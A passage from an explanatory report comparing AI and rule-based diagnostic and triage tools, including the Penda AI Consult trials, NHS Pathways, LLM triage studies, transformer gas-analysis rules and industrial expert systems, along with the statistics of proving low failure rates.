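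The Gates Foundation funded a later, separate trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which ran from April to July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care or harm from a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged the reported events without knowing which group the patient was in.

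| Measure | Source of the information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, first study | Clinicians' notes | 16% fewer with AI Consult |
| Patients not feeling better, first study | Phone calls | 3.8% with, 4.3% without; not significant |
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded, second study | Clinicians' notes | Better with AI Consult (odds ratio 1.74, 95% interval 1.28 to 2.36) |
| Treatment failure, second study | Phone calls and expert panel | 2.2% with, 2.0% without (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08) |
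| Death or hospital admission, second study | Follow-up and expert panel | 14 patients with, 17 without; not significant |

AI Consult clearly improved clinicians' notes, but neither study showed a clear benefit in patient outcomes. One possible reason is that better notes do not always mean better care. AI Consult warns clinicians about gaps in their notes, and the raters judged those same notes. A clinician who asked the right questions but recorded few of the answers would look worse than one whom AI Consult had prompted to fill in the record. However, the raters also found fewer wrong diagnoses and inappropriate drugs, so the improvement is unlikely to be only in record-keeping.

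The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, since its sample was chosen to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The best estimate is that AI Consult led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If that estimate is right, the benefit would be well worth the cost of running the model, which was about four US cents per patient.

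The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds ratio leans in its favour. This can happen because the adjustment accounts for differences between clinics, and the groups were unevenly spread across them. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it. If such clinics had higher failure rates in both groups, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

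Some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult before, because the trial began on 22 April in the same chain of clinics where the first study had ended on 18 April. During the first study, the share of visits in which clinicians' initial entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, so they seem to have learned from the tool. Any clinicians in the control group who still applied what they had learned would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

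Two weeks is also too short to reveal some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. She says she would otherwise have missed it and sent the child home. If he had then stayed well for 14 days, the trial would probably have counted the visit as a success.

### Why accurate advice can change so little

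An invented example shows how the benefit can shrink. A doctor working alone diagnoses 90 out of 100 patients correctly. The program lists the right disease for seven of the other ten, but the doctor accepts only two of those seven suggestions. For one of the 90, the doctor drops a correct diagnosis in favour of a wrong suggestion. With the program, the doctor therefore diagnoses 91 patients correctly. A trial would need roughly 27,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, more than 20 times as many as DDX-BRO had.

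Most doctors in DDX-BRO appear to have been right already. Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, found that later diagnoses contradicted the emergency department's in only 8.4% of the trial's patients. This may be too low, because the researchers assumed that a diagnosis was unchanged if the patient had no recorded follow-up care. It is also difficult to judge whether two diagnoses really differ, and the two doctors who did so scored 0.4 for agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Isabel Pro is meant to broaden the range of diseases a doctor considers, but 79% of patients in its group had no alternative diagnosis recorded at discharge, compared with 78% under usual care. Residents may have considered its suggestions and ruled them out without writing them down.

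Doctors also ignore good suggestions or never ask for any. Riches and colleagues cite two studies in which doctors passed over the right diagnosis after a program had listed it, and they suspect that long lists make this more likely. In one group with free access to Isabel, only 7.9% said they used it more than once a week. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* reports that a diagnostic reminder system prevented a small but significant number of errors in real paediatric care, though problems with computer or internet access often kept doctors from using it.

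Clinicians may not act on advice even when it is displayed automatically. In the first month of Penda's rollout, clinicians who saw red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then coached its clinicians, told them how they ranked against their peers and praised those who did well, and the number of unresolved alerts fell substantially. The later trial added no such incentives. The expert panel judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified for 71.6% of the red alerts it reviewed. The panel had approved of most of the advice, so clinicians probably often did too little in response to it.

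A program's usefulness also depends on what the doctor has found out so far. Emergency doctors gather facts piece by piece, often while looking after several patients. *A Novel Use of an Electronic Differential Diagnosis Generator* notes that Isabel Pro can use laboratory and imaging results. The Swiss residents were supposed to consult it before ordering tests, though they could do so again later. In Nairobi, GPT-4o had access to Njeri's notes but not to the sound of the infant's heart.

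Doctors can also err by accepting bad advice. Riches and colleagues report that doctors who consulted either of two older programs then dropped a correct diagnosis in about 6% of cases. When Ramnarayan and colleagues tested Isabel on simulated cases, doctors and students added at least one important diagnosis in 12.5% of 751 attempts and never deleted one. However, they dropped important tests from their plans in 44 attempts.

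*Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system* describes a trial in which medical students diagnosed three written cases with or without Ada, a symptom checker. Using Ada had no significant benefit overall. In the third case, Ada ranked the right disease first only 4% of the time, and students who used it were right 20% of the time, compared with 35% for students without it. Ada often gave wrong diagnoses higher probabilities than correct ones.

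Encouraging doctors to follow advice more often can make over-reliance worse. Penda measured its clinicians by how many red alerts they left unresolved. A clinician can improve that score by acting on every alert, including the few that the trial's panel considered unsafe or inappropriate.

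## Emergency triage: fixed question trees and chatbots

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, often before anyone knows the diagnosis. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the person needs or, at worst, telling someone with an emergency to stay at home. Over-triage means recommending more urgent care than necessary. It rarely harms the person who gets the advice, but it fills ambulances and emergency departments that other people need. Unlike the clinicians in Nairobi, patients who triage themselves with a website or chatbot usually lack the training to catch its mistakes.

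### How NHS Pathways works

NHS Pathways is the software behind England's 111 telephone line for urgent medical problems and over half of its 999 ambulance services. It supports more than 23 million calls a year, according to a letter from NHS England (2024) to a coroner. It is a rule-based expert system, a tree of fixed questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an outcome, such as an ambulance or self-care. It is not meant to diagnose. The health advisers who ask the questions are trained in the software but are not clinicians.

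NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes three modules:

1. The adviser asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, and about a few conditions that callers usually recognise correctly, such as heart attack and stroke. A serious enough answer sends an ambulance without further questions.
2. The adviser selects the caller's main or worst symptom with the help of a picture of the body, then works through the questions for that symptom, starting with the most dangerous possibilities.
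3. A clinician can take over if the call becomes too complex, using a module that advisers cannot open.

The questioning stops as soon as the answers fail to rule out something serious, so people with minor problems answer the most questions. Some defaults add further caution. NHS Digital (2019), which then ran the software, told another coroner that anyone with severe abdominal pain got at least an urgent referral to primary care. The questions about severe pain therefore left out recent surgery, although those about milder pain covered it.

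Clinicians write the questions, and senior doctors from the medical royal colleges review them. NHS Pathways' *2025 archived clinical release notes* list five numbered releases between December 2024 and December 2025. Advisers must complete the training for each release before using it on real calls.

### A chest-pain call

Suppose a man who had a heart attack five years ago rings 111. Last night he had a tight pain across his chest, but it has gone. In simplified form, the call goes like this:

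1. He is conscious, is breathing normally and does not think he is having a heart attack, so the first module does not send an ambulance.
2. The adviser selects chest pain as the main symptom.
3. The adviser asks whether he has pain spreading from his chest, upper back or upper abdomen now. He says no.
4. The adviser asks whether he has had any such pain in the last 24 hours. He says yes.
5. Because he also has a history of heart disease, he gets a Category 2 ambulance, the second most urgent of four levels.

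The NHS Pathways team added the fourth question in July 2024 to catch people whose pain had stopped.

Everything after step 2 depends on the symptom the adviser selects. In 2023 a man in Greater Manchester rang 999 with pain under his arm, shaking, sweating and breathlessness. The adviser chose "Arm Pain or Swelling". The man said he had no chest pain and had never had a heart attack, and he got a Category 3 response. Police later rang twice on his behalf and reported chest pain, and both calls were classed as Category 2, but he died. NHS England told the coroner that asking more about the pain might have led the adviser to choose chest pain, though the ambulance service judged that the first call was triaged correctly given the man's answers.

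The rules were fixed throughout, but the outcome changed with the description of the pain. In the online version of 111, the patient chooses which symptom to enter. The service covers about 120 topics and, as the NHS explains, can triage only one symptom at a time.

### Missed emergencies and unnecessary ambulances

HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 reports since 2015 in which coroners raised safety concerns about NHS Pathways. Lovell's *Safety concerns raised about software used to triage NHS 111 calls* reports that some coroners thought the software's questions were not precise enough to draw out vital information. Eleven reports among many millions of calls do not give an error rate, because most mistakes never reach a coroner and a coroner's concern does not prove that the software caused a death.

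The weak point was sometimes the human check on the software. In the abdominal pain case that NHS Digital reviewed, the rules recommended an ambulance. A clinician checking the call under a local procedure changed this to contacting primary care within two hours, and the woman died.

Fixed question trees over-triage because they are designed to act on any emergency they cannot rule out. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 callers have an emergency, and a rule catches 19 of them but also flags 10% of the other 980. It would send 117 ambulances, 98 of them unnecessarily. In June 2025 the NHS Pathways team revised its questions about limb pain partly to "safely reduce" Category 3 ambulances.

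The team can check some rules against what happened to patients. When it followed up 111 callers with very low blood oxygen (below 90%), it found that hospitals had admitted about half of them. The team thinks most would not have reached Category 2 without the oxygen reading. Admission is only a rough test of whether the ambulance was necessary, since some patients need urgent assessment before they can safely go home.

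### Symptom checkers, language models and laypeople

Symptom checkers are websites and apps that ask about symptoms and advise people where to seek care. Some use rules, some use neural networks, and some companies say only that they use "AI". *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of these tools, LLMs and people without medical training. The review's accuracy figures imply the following error rates, because any mistake about an emergency is under-triage and any mistake about a self-care case is over-triage.

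| | Emergencies under-triaged, average (range) | Self-care cases over-triaged, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom checkers | 25.5% (0% to 43%) | 57.9% (26% to 100%) |
| LLMs | 33.3% (13% to 50%) | 89.2% (83% to 94%) |
| Laypeople | 32.1% (21% to 43%) | 64.4% (53% to 75%) |

These averages combine different studies and cases, and the LLMs were mostly GPT-4 or older. Most of the cases were invented and clearer than real ones. NHS 111 online chose the right level of care in 66.1% of cases on average, but this ranged from 52.2% to 80.0% across studies.

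*Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* offers a fairer comparison, with 91 laypeople and 15 symptom checkers tested on the same 45 cases. The laypeople were right 60.9% of the time and the checkers 58%. The checkers recognised 80.6% of the emergencies, but later apps did worse. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* tested those available in 2020 on the same cases, and they missed over 40% of the emergencies. A curated tool can therefore be less safe than its users expect, and people outside the company can read the rules of only some of these tools.

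### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it that month on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and gender. For each case, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, which stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. The study log lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini.

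It under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), but these errors came from only two conditions. Worsening asthma accounted for 28 of them, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other 5. It never under-triaged in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection. It over-triaged 64.8% of the cases suitable for home monitoring. That rate was 95.3% when the case gave only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it included measurements such as blood tests.

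ChatGPT Health sometimes identified the condition but misjudged its urgency. It told one patient that the results were "most consistent with early or mild" ketoacidosis, then recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Therefore, o1's strong diagnoses from emergency department records in Boston do not show that it would triage safely.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated the test on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used one variant of each case. On the four emergency cases, the under-triage rate depended heavily on the format:

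| Case description | Form of answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as under-triage advised same-day care. Two LLMs that scored the answers placed this advice in the "24 to 48 hours" category. Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. A doctor who reviewed a sample did not agree that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately.

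The 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, because it depends on two conditions and a disputed boundary. The retest does not show that chatbots are safe either, because none of its formats gave the model the patient's reply, and four emergency cases are far too few to estimate a rate of rare, dangerous errors. LLM products also differ: *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool for doctors tended towards caution.

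Asking another question is often the right next step. NHS Pathways does this by design, but chatbots often give advice too soon. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that revealed information in stages. Even when told to be brief, safe and focused on action, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of replies where that was the correct next step. In one example, a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" and ChatGPT-5.5 gave self-care advice and a long list of emergency signs before asking its questions. GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases and classified all the replies, so the results partly reflect one model's judgement. Making an LLM follow nurses' written telephone guidelines may help, since this raised accuracy from 47% to 95% in *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026).

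### What people do with the advice

An Oxford-led experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 found that chatbots assessed medical scenarios much better alone than people did with their help. The researchers gave written scenarios to 1,298 British adults. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used one of these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than a control group that used its usual sources. Users often left out important details, and the models' replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

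*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial in which 600 laypeople judged the urgency of a real patient's symptoms before and after seeing finished advice from ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, without conversing with either. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada, which had not helped medical students diagnose written cases, but stayed about the same with ChatGPT (54.8% before, 54.2% after).

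Most of Ada's benefit came from minor problems. The share of self-care cases that people judged correctly rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada and fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT. People recognised more emergencies after seeing either tool's advice, but the trial included too few emergencies to establish a benefit. The ChatGPT answers date from 2024 or earlier, so a current model might do better.

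### Three ways an LLM's answer can change

An LLM's triage advice can change when someone repeats the same message, when a patient words it differently, or when the provider updates the model, and each of these changes needs a different test.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues measured repeatability by sending each model the same asthma case 25 times and asking it to pick one of four lettered answers. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department four times and Gemini 3 Flash six times. Two randomly chosen GPT-5.2 runs would therefore differ 28% of the time on whether to choose the emergency department. Two Claude models chose it every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose it, and the study counted its answers as wrong.

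The form of the question had a much larger effect in the same experiment. When the models could answer in free text instead of choosing a letter, all five recommended emergency care in all 25 runs. A hospital that tested GPT-5.2 only in free text would not have predicted how it would behave in software that asked for a letter.

Irrelevant details can also change the response. Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark in which family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of care were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with the remark and 8 of 240 without it. They found no significant effect of race or gender, though the study could have missed a modest one.

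A more worrying example concerned a patient who was thinking of suicide and had identified a method. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 versions of the case that described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included laboratory results and vital signs. The study does not show whether the LLM or a separate safety filter controlled the message.

Patients' wording matters in specialist care too. *Clinical prompts reshape LLM accuracy in otolaryngology* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 120 ear, nose and throat cases less accurately from lay descriptions than from doctors' wording. A fixed tree avoids many of these effects because users can't enter irrelevant remarks, but they also can't enter a relevant fact that the tree's designers left out, such as recent surgery in someone with severe abdominal pain.

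An overall accuracy score can miss important changes between versions of a model. *PSEBench* (2026) tested models on triaging reports of patient safety incidents, a related task in which some ambiguous reports need to go to a person. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had about the same overall accuracy, but GPT-5 scored 7.8 out of 100 on referring ambiguous cases, while GPT-5.5 scored 66.5. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy after an update could miss an equally large change for the worse.

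NHS Pathways also changes, and a new release can introduce mistakes, just as changes to codes silently disabled hospital drug alerts. But its developers can replay an old call through the new questions. NHS Digital did this for the woman with abdominal pain and found that the newer version would still recommend an ambulance. A hospital that has kept its old cases can also replay them through a new LLM, but it cannot read a list of the rules that changed. Users of ChatGPT Health could not choose which model they used.

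### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to zero addresses only the first kind of change. Before an LLM picks a token, it gives each candidate a score z. At temperature T, the probability of picking candidate i is

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where the sum covers all the candidates. As T falls towards zero, the candidate with the highest score takes all the probability.

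Suppose a model must answer "emergency" or "doctor". It scores them 2.0 and 1.9 for one description of an asthma attack, but 1.9 and 2.0 for another description with the same meaning.

| Temperature | Chance of "emergency", first wording | Chance of "emergency", second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, both patients get an answer that is close to a coin toss. At zero, each gets the same answer every time, but the two patients get opposite answers. Repeating either message would suggest that the model was reliable. (As the tests by Suzuki and Thinking Machines showed, the servers' arithmetic can still cause some variation at zero.)

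The wording matters much less when one answer scores far above the other, which may be why ChatGPT Health never under-triaged a stroke. But nobody can tell in advance which descriptions will give two answers similar scores. Developers have to try many wordings to see when the answer changes, and a patient may still use one the developers did not try.

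## Fault diagnosis in power transformers and other machines

Engineers usually diagnose machines from measurements, so they mostly avoid the problems that patients' wording causes in medical triage. Power transformers suit fixed rules particularly well because their faults leave chemical traces with known physical causes, and engineers have had an international standard for interpreting those traces since 1978. If readable rules can't diagnose transformers reliably, they are unlikely to do better where the evidence is vaguer.

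### What the gases show

A power transformer changes the voltage of electricity on the grid. Its windings sit in a tank of mineral oil, which insulates and cools them. Overheating or sparking breaks up the oil molecules, and the fragments recombine into gases that dissolve in the oil. Engineers take a sample of the oil, and a laboratory measures each gas in parts per million (ppm).

Different faults produce different gases. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Mineral oil-filled electrical equipment in service* (2022), the current edition of the standard IEC 60599, explains the chemistry. Weak electrical discharges mainly release hydrogen because they break the weakest bonds, those between carbon and hydrogen. Above about 500 °C, the oil yields more ethylene than ethane or methane. Acetylene needs at least 800 to 1,200 °C followed by rapid cooling, so a large amount of it usually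 means an electric arc. Unlike many of MYCIN's rules, the rules linking gases to faults have a physical explanation that an engineer can check.

The standard's main table uses three ratios between gases:

| Fault | Acetylene / ethylene | Methane / hydrogen | Ethylene / ethane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial discharge (a spark that only partly bridges the insulation) | any | below 0.1 | below 0.2 |
| Low-energy discharge | above 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | above 1 |
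| High-energy discharge | 0.6 to 2.5 | 0.1 to 1 | above 2 |
| Overheating below 300 °C | any | above 1 (a weak guide) | below 1 |
| Overheating, 300 to 700 °C | below 0.1 | above 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Overheating above 700 °C | below 0.2 | above 1 | above 4 |

Here are two invented samples, in ppm:

| | Hydrogen | Methane | Ethane | Ethylene | Acetylene | Three ratios, in the same order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
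| Sample A | 50 | 150 | 40 | 250 | 5 | 0.02, 3, 6.25 | Overheating above 700 °C |
| Sample B | 50 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 0.4, 2, 5 | No match |

The gases in Sample B nearly match the pattern for severe overheating, but there is too much acetylene. There is also too much methane for either kind of arc. The transformer might have two faults at once, or gas from a new fault might have mixed with gas left by an old one.

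### Is "no diagnosis" a weakness?

IEC lists the lack of a diagnosis in some cases as a limitation of the 1978 edition. The current edition still has gaps in its main table, but it adds a rougher table for samples that the main table can't classify. In the rougher table, an acetylene/ethylene ratio above 0.2 indicates some kind of discharge, so sample B gets at least a broad label.

A blank result is also useful, because it shows that the rules don't fit this transformer. The engineer can then take another sample, look at earlier results or call in a specialist. There is often time for this with a transformer, but there may not be with a caller who has chest pain, so NHS Pathways sends help when it can't rule out an emergency. A blank result helps only if people notice it, however. Software that displayed "no matching fault" in the same way as "no fault" would be as misleading as the hospital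 drug alerts that silently stopped.

Michel Duval's triangle, which dates from the 1970s, avoids blanks altogether. It uses only methane, ethylene and acetylene, and converts each to a percentage of their total:

% acetylene = 100 × acetylene / (methane + ethylene + acetylene)

The three percentages fix a point in a triangle, and the named fault zones cover the whole triangle. Sample A again falls in the zone for overheating above 700 °C. Sample B is 41.7% methane, 41.7% ethylene and 16.7% acetylene, which puts it in a zone for mixed electrical and thermal faults. That diagnosis is plausible, but if the instrument had read ethylene 15% too low, at 85 ppm, the point would have moved into the zone for high-energy discharges. IEC's main table would still have returned no match. Transformers Magazine's *DGA monitor accuracy* (2023) reports that international guidance recommends a maximum error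 of 15% for a complete monitoring system, and that errors in the field may be closer to 50%.

The triangle also leaves out evidence that might reveal a bad measurement. Reinhausen's *The Duval triangle explained in 3 minutes*, a guide from an equipment manufacturer, works through a sample with 2,908 ppm of acetylene and only 8 ppm of hydrogen. The sample falls in the triangle's low-energy discharge zone. Its methane/hydrogen ratio is 164, and it matches no fault in the IEC table. Arcing normally produces plenty of hydrogen, so some may have escaped from the oil or the sample. The lack of an IEC match would give an engineer a reason to investigate this that the triangle's result alone would not.

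*Comparative Performance Study of Dissolved Gas Analysis (DGA) Methods* (Wajid, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2023) reports gas readings from 22 transformers in Pakistan. IEC's current main table, applied to these readings, gives no diagnosis for at least four of the transformers, and a fifth has a ratio exactly on a boundary. But Duval's triangle places the four undiagnosed transformers in the zone for overheating above 700 °C.

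That answer is doubtful for two of the four. One had only 8 ppm of methane and 50 ppm of ethylene, and none of its five diagnostic gases was above the range IEC gives as typical for working transformers, although its carbon monoxide was high. The triangle has no zone for a healthy transformer, so users have to check the gas levels before applying it. For the other, the triangle indicates severe overheating, while a rough fallback table in the same IEC standard indicates a discharge.

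A "no diagnosis" result is a safety feature when the engineer can investigate further, but it means the method diagnoses fewer cases. A manager with hundreds of transformers and few specialists may prefer the Duval triangle's best guess. It would be safest to show both results and warn the user when they disagree.

### How accurate are the rules?

To measure accuracy, researchers compare each method's answer with what engineers found when they inspected the transformer. *Towards Precise Interpretation of Oil Transformers via Novel Combined Techniques* reports these results:

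| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rogers' four ratios, refined | 59.9% |
| Duval's triangle | 66.3% |
| IEC ratios, refined | 66.9% |
| Neural network | 81.7% |
| Conditional probabilities | 82.8% |
| Combination of several methods | 85.3% |

The older rules were wrong or gave no answer for about a third or more of the samples. The neural network did much better, but so did a method that calculates the probability of each fault, and engineers can inspect those probabilities. This fits Rudin's claim that readable models can often match opaque ones when the data are a table of meaningful measurements. The older rules did worse than the network more because their thresholds were crude than because they were readable.

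Other studies give very different figures. Kashiwagi, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Prognostics and Health Management of Power Transformers*, cite a 2015 result of 93.94% for Duval's triangle, 28 percentage points higher than in the table above. They consider Duval's methods better than ratio methods, which often give inconclusive results when faults are mixed or changing. Their own system forecasts gas levels and gives a probability for each of Duval's zones, so a sample near a boundary doesn't get a single confident label.

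Wajid and colleagues rank the methods differently, with one that uses three newer ratios first at 90% accuracy. The study covers 22 transformers, and 20 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 71% to 99%. The study also contains errors. It reports carbon monoxide as 133% of the gas in one transformer, and its version of the IEC table classifies another transformer's fault as a high-energy discharge, while the current table classifies it as a low-energy one. Readable rules are easy to check, but people can also copy them wrongly, and a program will then apply the wrong version consistently.

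Evidence on LLMs is thinner. In *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents*, Chethan Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2026) added transformers to AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for LLMs that do industrial maintenance tasks. One tool, which they describe as LLM-based, classifies faults from gas ratios. They scored the quality of their test scenarios, not the diagnoses, so their results can't be compared with the accuracy of the rules.

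An LLM adds little to the calculation itself. A dozen-line program can do three divisions and look up the result, and it will give the same answer every time. An LLM might be more useful for reading repair records and inspection notes. They can explain a strange gas reading, but none of these methods uses them.

### An expert system that lasted

MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, but a system based partly on its design monitored power stations for decades. In the mid-1970s Robert Osborne, a manager at the American manufacturer Westinghouse, backed a program to predict faults in turbines and generators from conditional probabilities. *Early AI Diagnostics at Westinghouse* (2019) recounts that the developers lacked accurate probabilities and asked experts to estimate them. The prototype handled three inputs and three outputs, and the company saw that the approach would not scale to a machine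 with over 1,000 sensors.

Westinghouse turned to Mark Fox of Carnegie Mellon University, who designed the Process Diagnosis System (PDS). This rule-based expert system used IF-THEN rules with certainty factors, as MYCIN did. Unlike MYCIN, it worked forwards from data that arrived automatically, so nobody had to type in answers.

The sensors failed more often than the machines. MYCIN's arithmetic handled this badly because it made a rule only as strong as its weakest premise. If a rule needed evidence from three sensors and one broke, setting that sensor's certainty to zero would cancel the evidence from the other two. Fox therefore added rules that changed other rules, so that when PDS concluded that a sensor was failing, it reduced that sensor's weight in every diagnosis that used it.

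The first commercial version, GenAID, began monitoring seven generators from a centre in Orlando, Florida, in March 1985, mainly to find cracks in their windings. About 98% of diagnoses reached the power station within two minutes of the data leaving it. By the end of the decade, there were over 10,000 rules in total for generators, steam turbines and water chemistry.

The service nearly disappeared in the 1990s. Deregulation led power companies to cut costs, and Westinghouse phased out the monitoring contracts. Siemens bought the business in 1998 and revived the system for a new generation of gas turbines. By 2015 it was monitoring more than 1,200 turbines and generators. The system had over 16,000 different outputs, 60% of them about faulty sensors rather than machines.

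The engineers had rewritten the rule engine at least five times. They had to adjust the rules whenever they added a machine, because machines differed and changed with upgrades. They looked for a commercial replacement but found nothing that could handle the existing rules. Later they added a statistical model that estimated what each sensor should read, and fed the difference between the expected and actual readings into the rules.

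These figures show that people used and paid for the system, but not how many failures it caught, missed or wrongly predicted. Some customers doubted its value. At one site with no major generator faults, the staff justified the cost by calculating that their advice on hydrogen cooling had made the generators more efficient.

PDS had advantages that hospital systems usually lack. The manufacturer designed the machines, employed the experts who wrote the rules, and ran the centre that used them. The centre's engineers spoke to plant operators every day and corrected rules that gave false alarms. Maintaining the rules was expensive, but a service contract paid for it, whereas MYCIN's research funding ran out.

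### Language models as maintenance engineers

Many industrial problems have no equivalent of the gas table. An engineer may need to find a machine's records, compare several sensors and decide whether to order a repair. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM agents, which choose and use software tools themselves, on more than 140 human-written requests for such work. The first version covered chillers and air-handling units. Users have since submitted over 500 agents to the benchmark's public platform.

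The benchmark later grew to 467 scenarios. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) found that failures clustered in tasks that required counting across documents, combining data from several sources or working out how equipment was connected. These are largely bookkeeping errors. For example, a database query can count last year's pump repairs exactly, while an LLM reading the work orders one by one may skip some.

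Finding the cause of a software failure is even harder. OpenRCA is a benchmark of 335 real failures, with 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites the benchmark's original result, in which the best model solved only about 11% of the failures, even with a specialised agent. That result dates from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

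*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) examined the benchmark's own agent, which writes programs to search the data. The agent often failed to look at all the available files and tended to settle on the first abnormal reading it found. The researchers then gave an agent the correct answer and asked it to look for evidence pointing to it. In some cases, the original agent had not followed evidence that was available to it. This audit can't show whether the original agent lacked knowledge or searched badly, because knowing the answer makes the evidence much easier to recognise.

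In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bad reasoning from bad searching. They ran six open models on OpenRCA and another dataset, with and without agent software, and sorted the reasoning errors into 16 types. Some types predicted whether the final answer would be wrong, which could help engineers decide when to distrust a diagnosis. However, another LLM labelled the errors, so some labels may be wrong.

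A fixed program does not stop early, since it checks every rule it has been given. But it can only find causes that someone anticipated, and large software systems change much faster than transformers do. *EviRCA* (2026) takes a middle course by separating evidence collection from the LLM's reasoning about the evidence.

### Showing that failures are rare

An accuracy of 90% would be excellent on OpenRCA but useless for a system that must almost never fail. Demonstrating a very low failure rate by testing takes a surprising number of tests, even if all of them succeed. Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests is

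(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 100 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 47,400.

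The tests must also be independent and resemble the cases the system will handle in use. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage stroke or three other emergencies in any of 128 responses. If those responses were independent, they would put its failure rate on these emergencies below 2.3%, but many were variants of the same few cases, so the true upper limit is higher.

Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, ran an LLM system 120 times on only two real failures at the Swedish company Westermo. Repeated runs are a good way to measure consistency, but even 120 correct answers would be very little evidence of how well the system would diagnose a third failure.

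For a small table of rules, a program can check every case instead of taking a sample. The boundaries in IEC's main table divide the acetylene/ethylene ratio into six ranges, the methane/hydrogen ratio into four and the ethylene/ethane ratio into five. That makes 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 combinations, not counting values exactly on a boundary:

| Faults matched | Combinations |
|---|---|
| One | 32 |
| Two (both kinds of discharge) | 2 |
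| None | 86 |

(This count treats the weak methane/hydrogen condition for mild overheating as a requirement.)

The check takes a fraction of a second and shows exactly what the table will do. It resembles the Stanford group's check of ONCOCIN's rules. The 86 empty combinations are less serious than they look because real oil rarely produces most of them, as the results from the 22 transformers in Pakistan suggest.

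However, this verifies only that the software follows the table. Checking whether the table identifies faults correctly requires opening transformers and inspecting them. Showing that it misidentifies fewer than 1 fault in 10,000 would require about 30,000 inspected transformers with no errors, just as it would for an LLM. The published rules, with accuracy figures between 60% and 94%, fall far short of that standard. Their advantage is that engineers know exactly which part still needs evidence.

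### What safety standards allow

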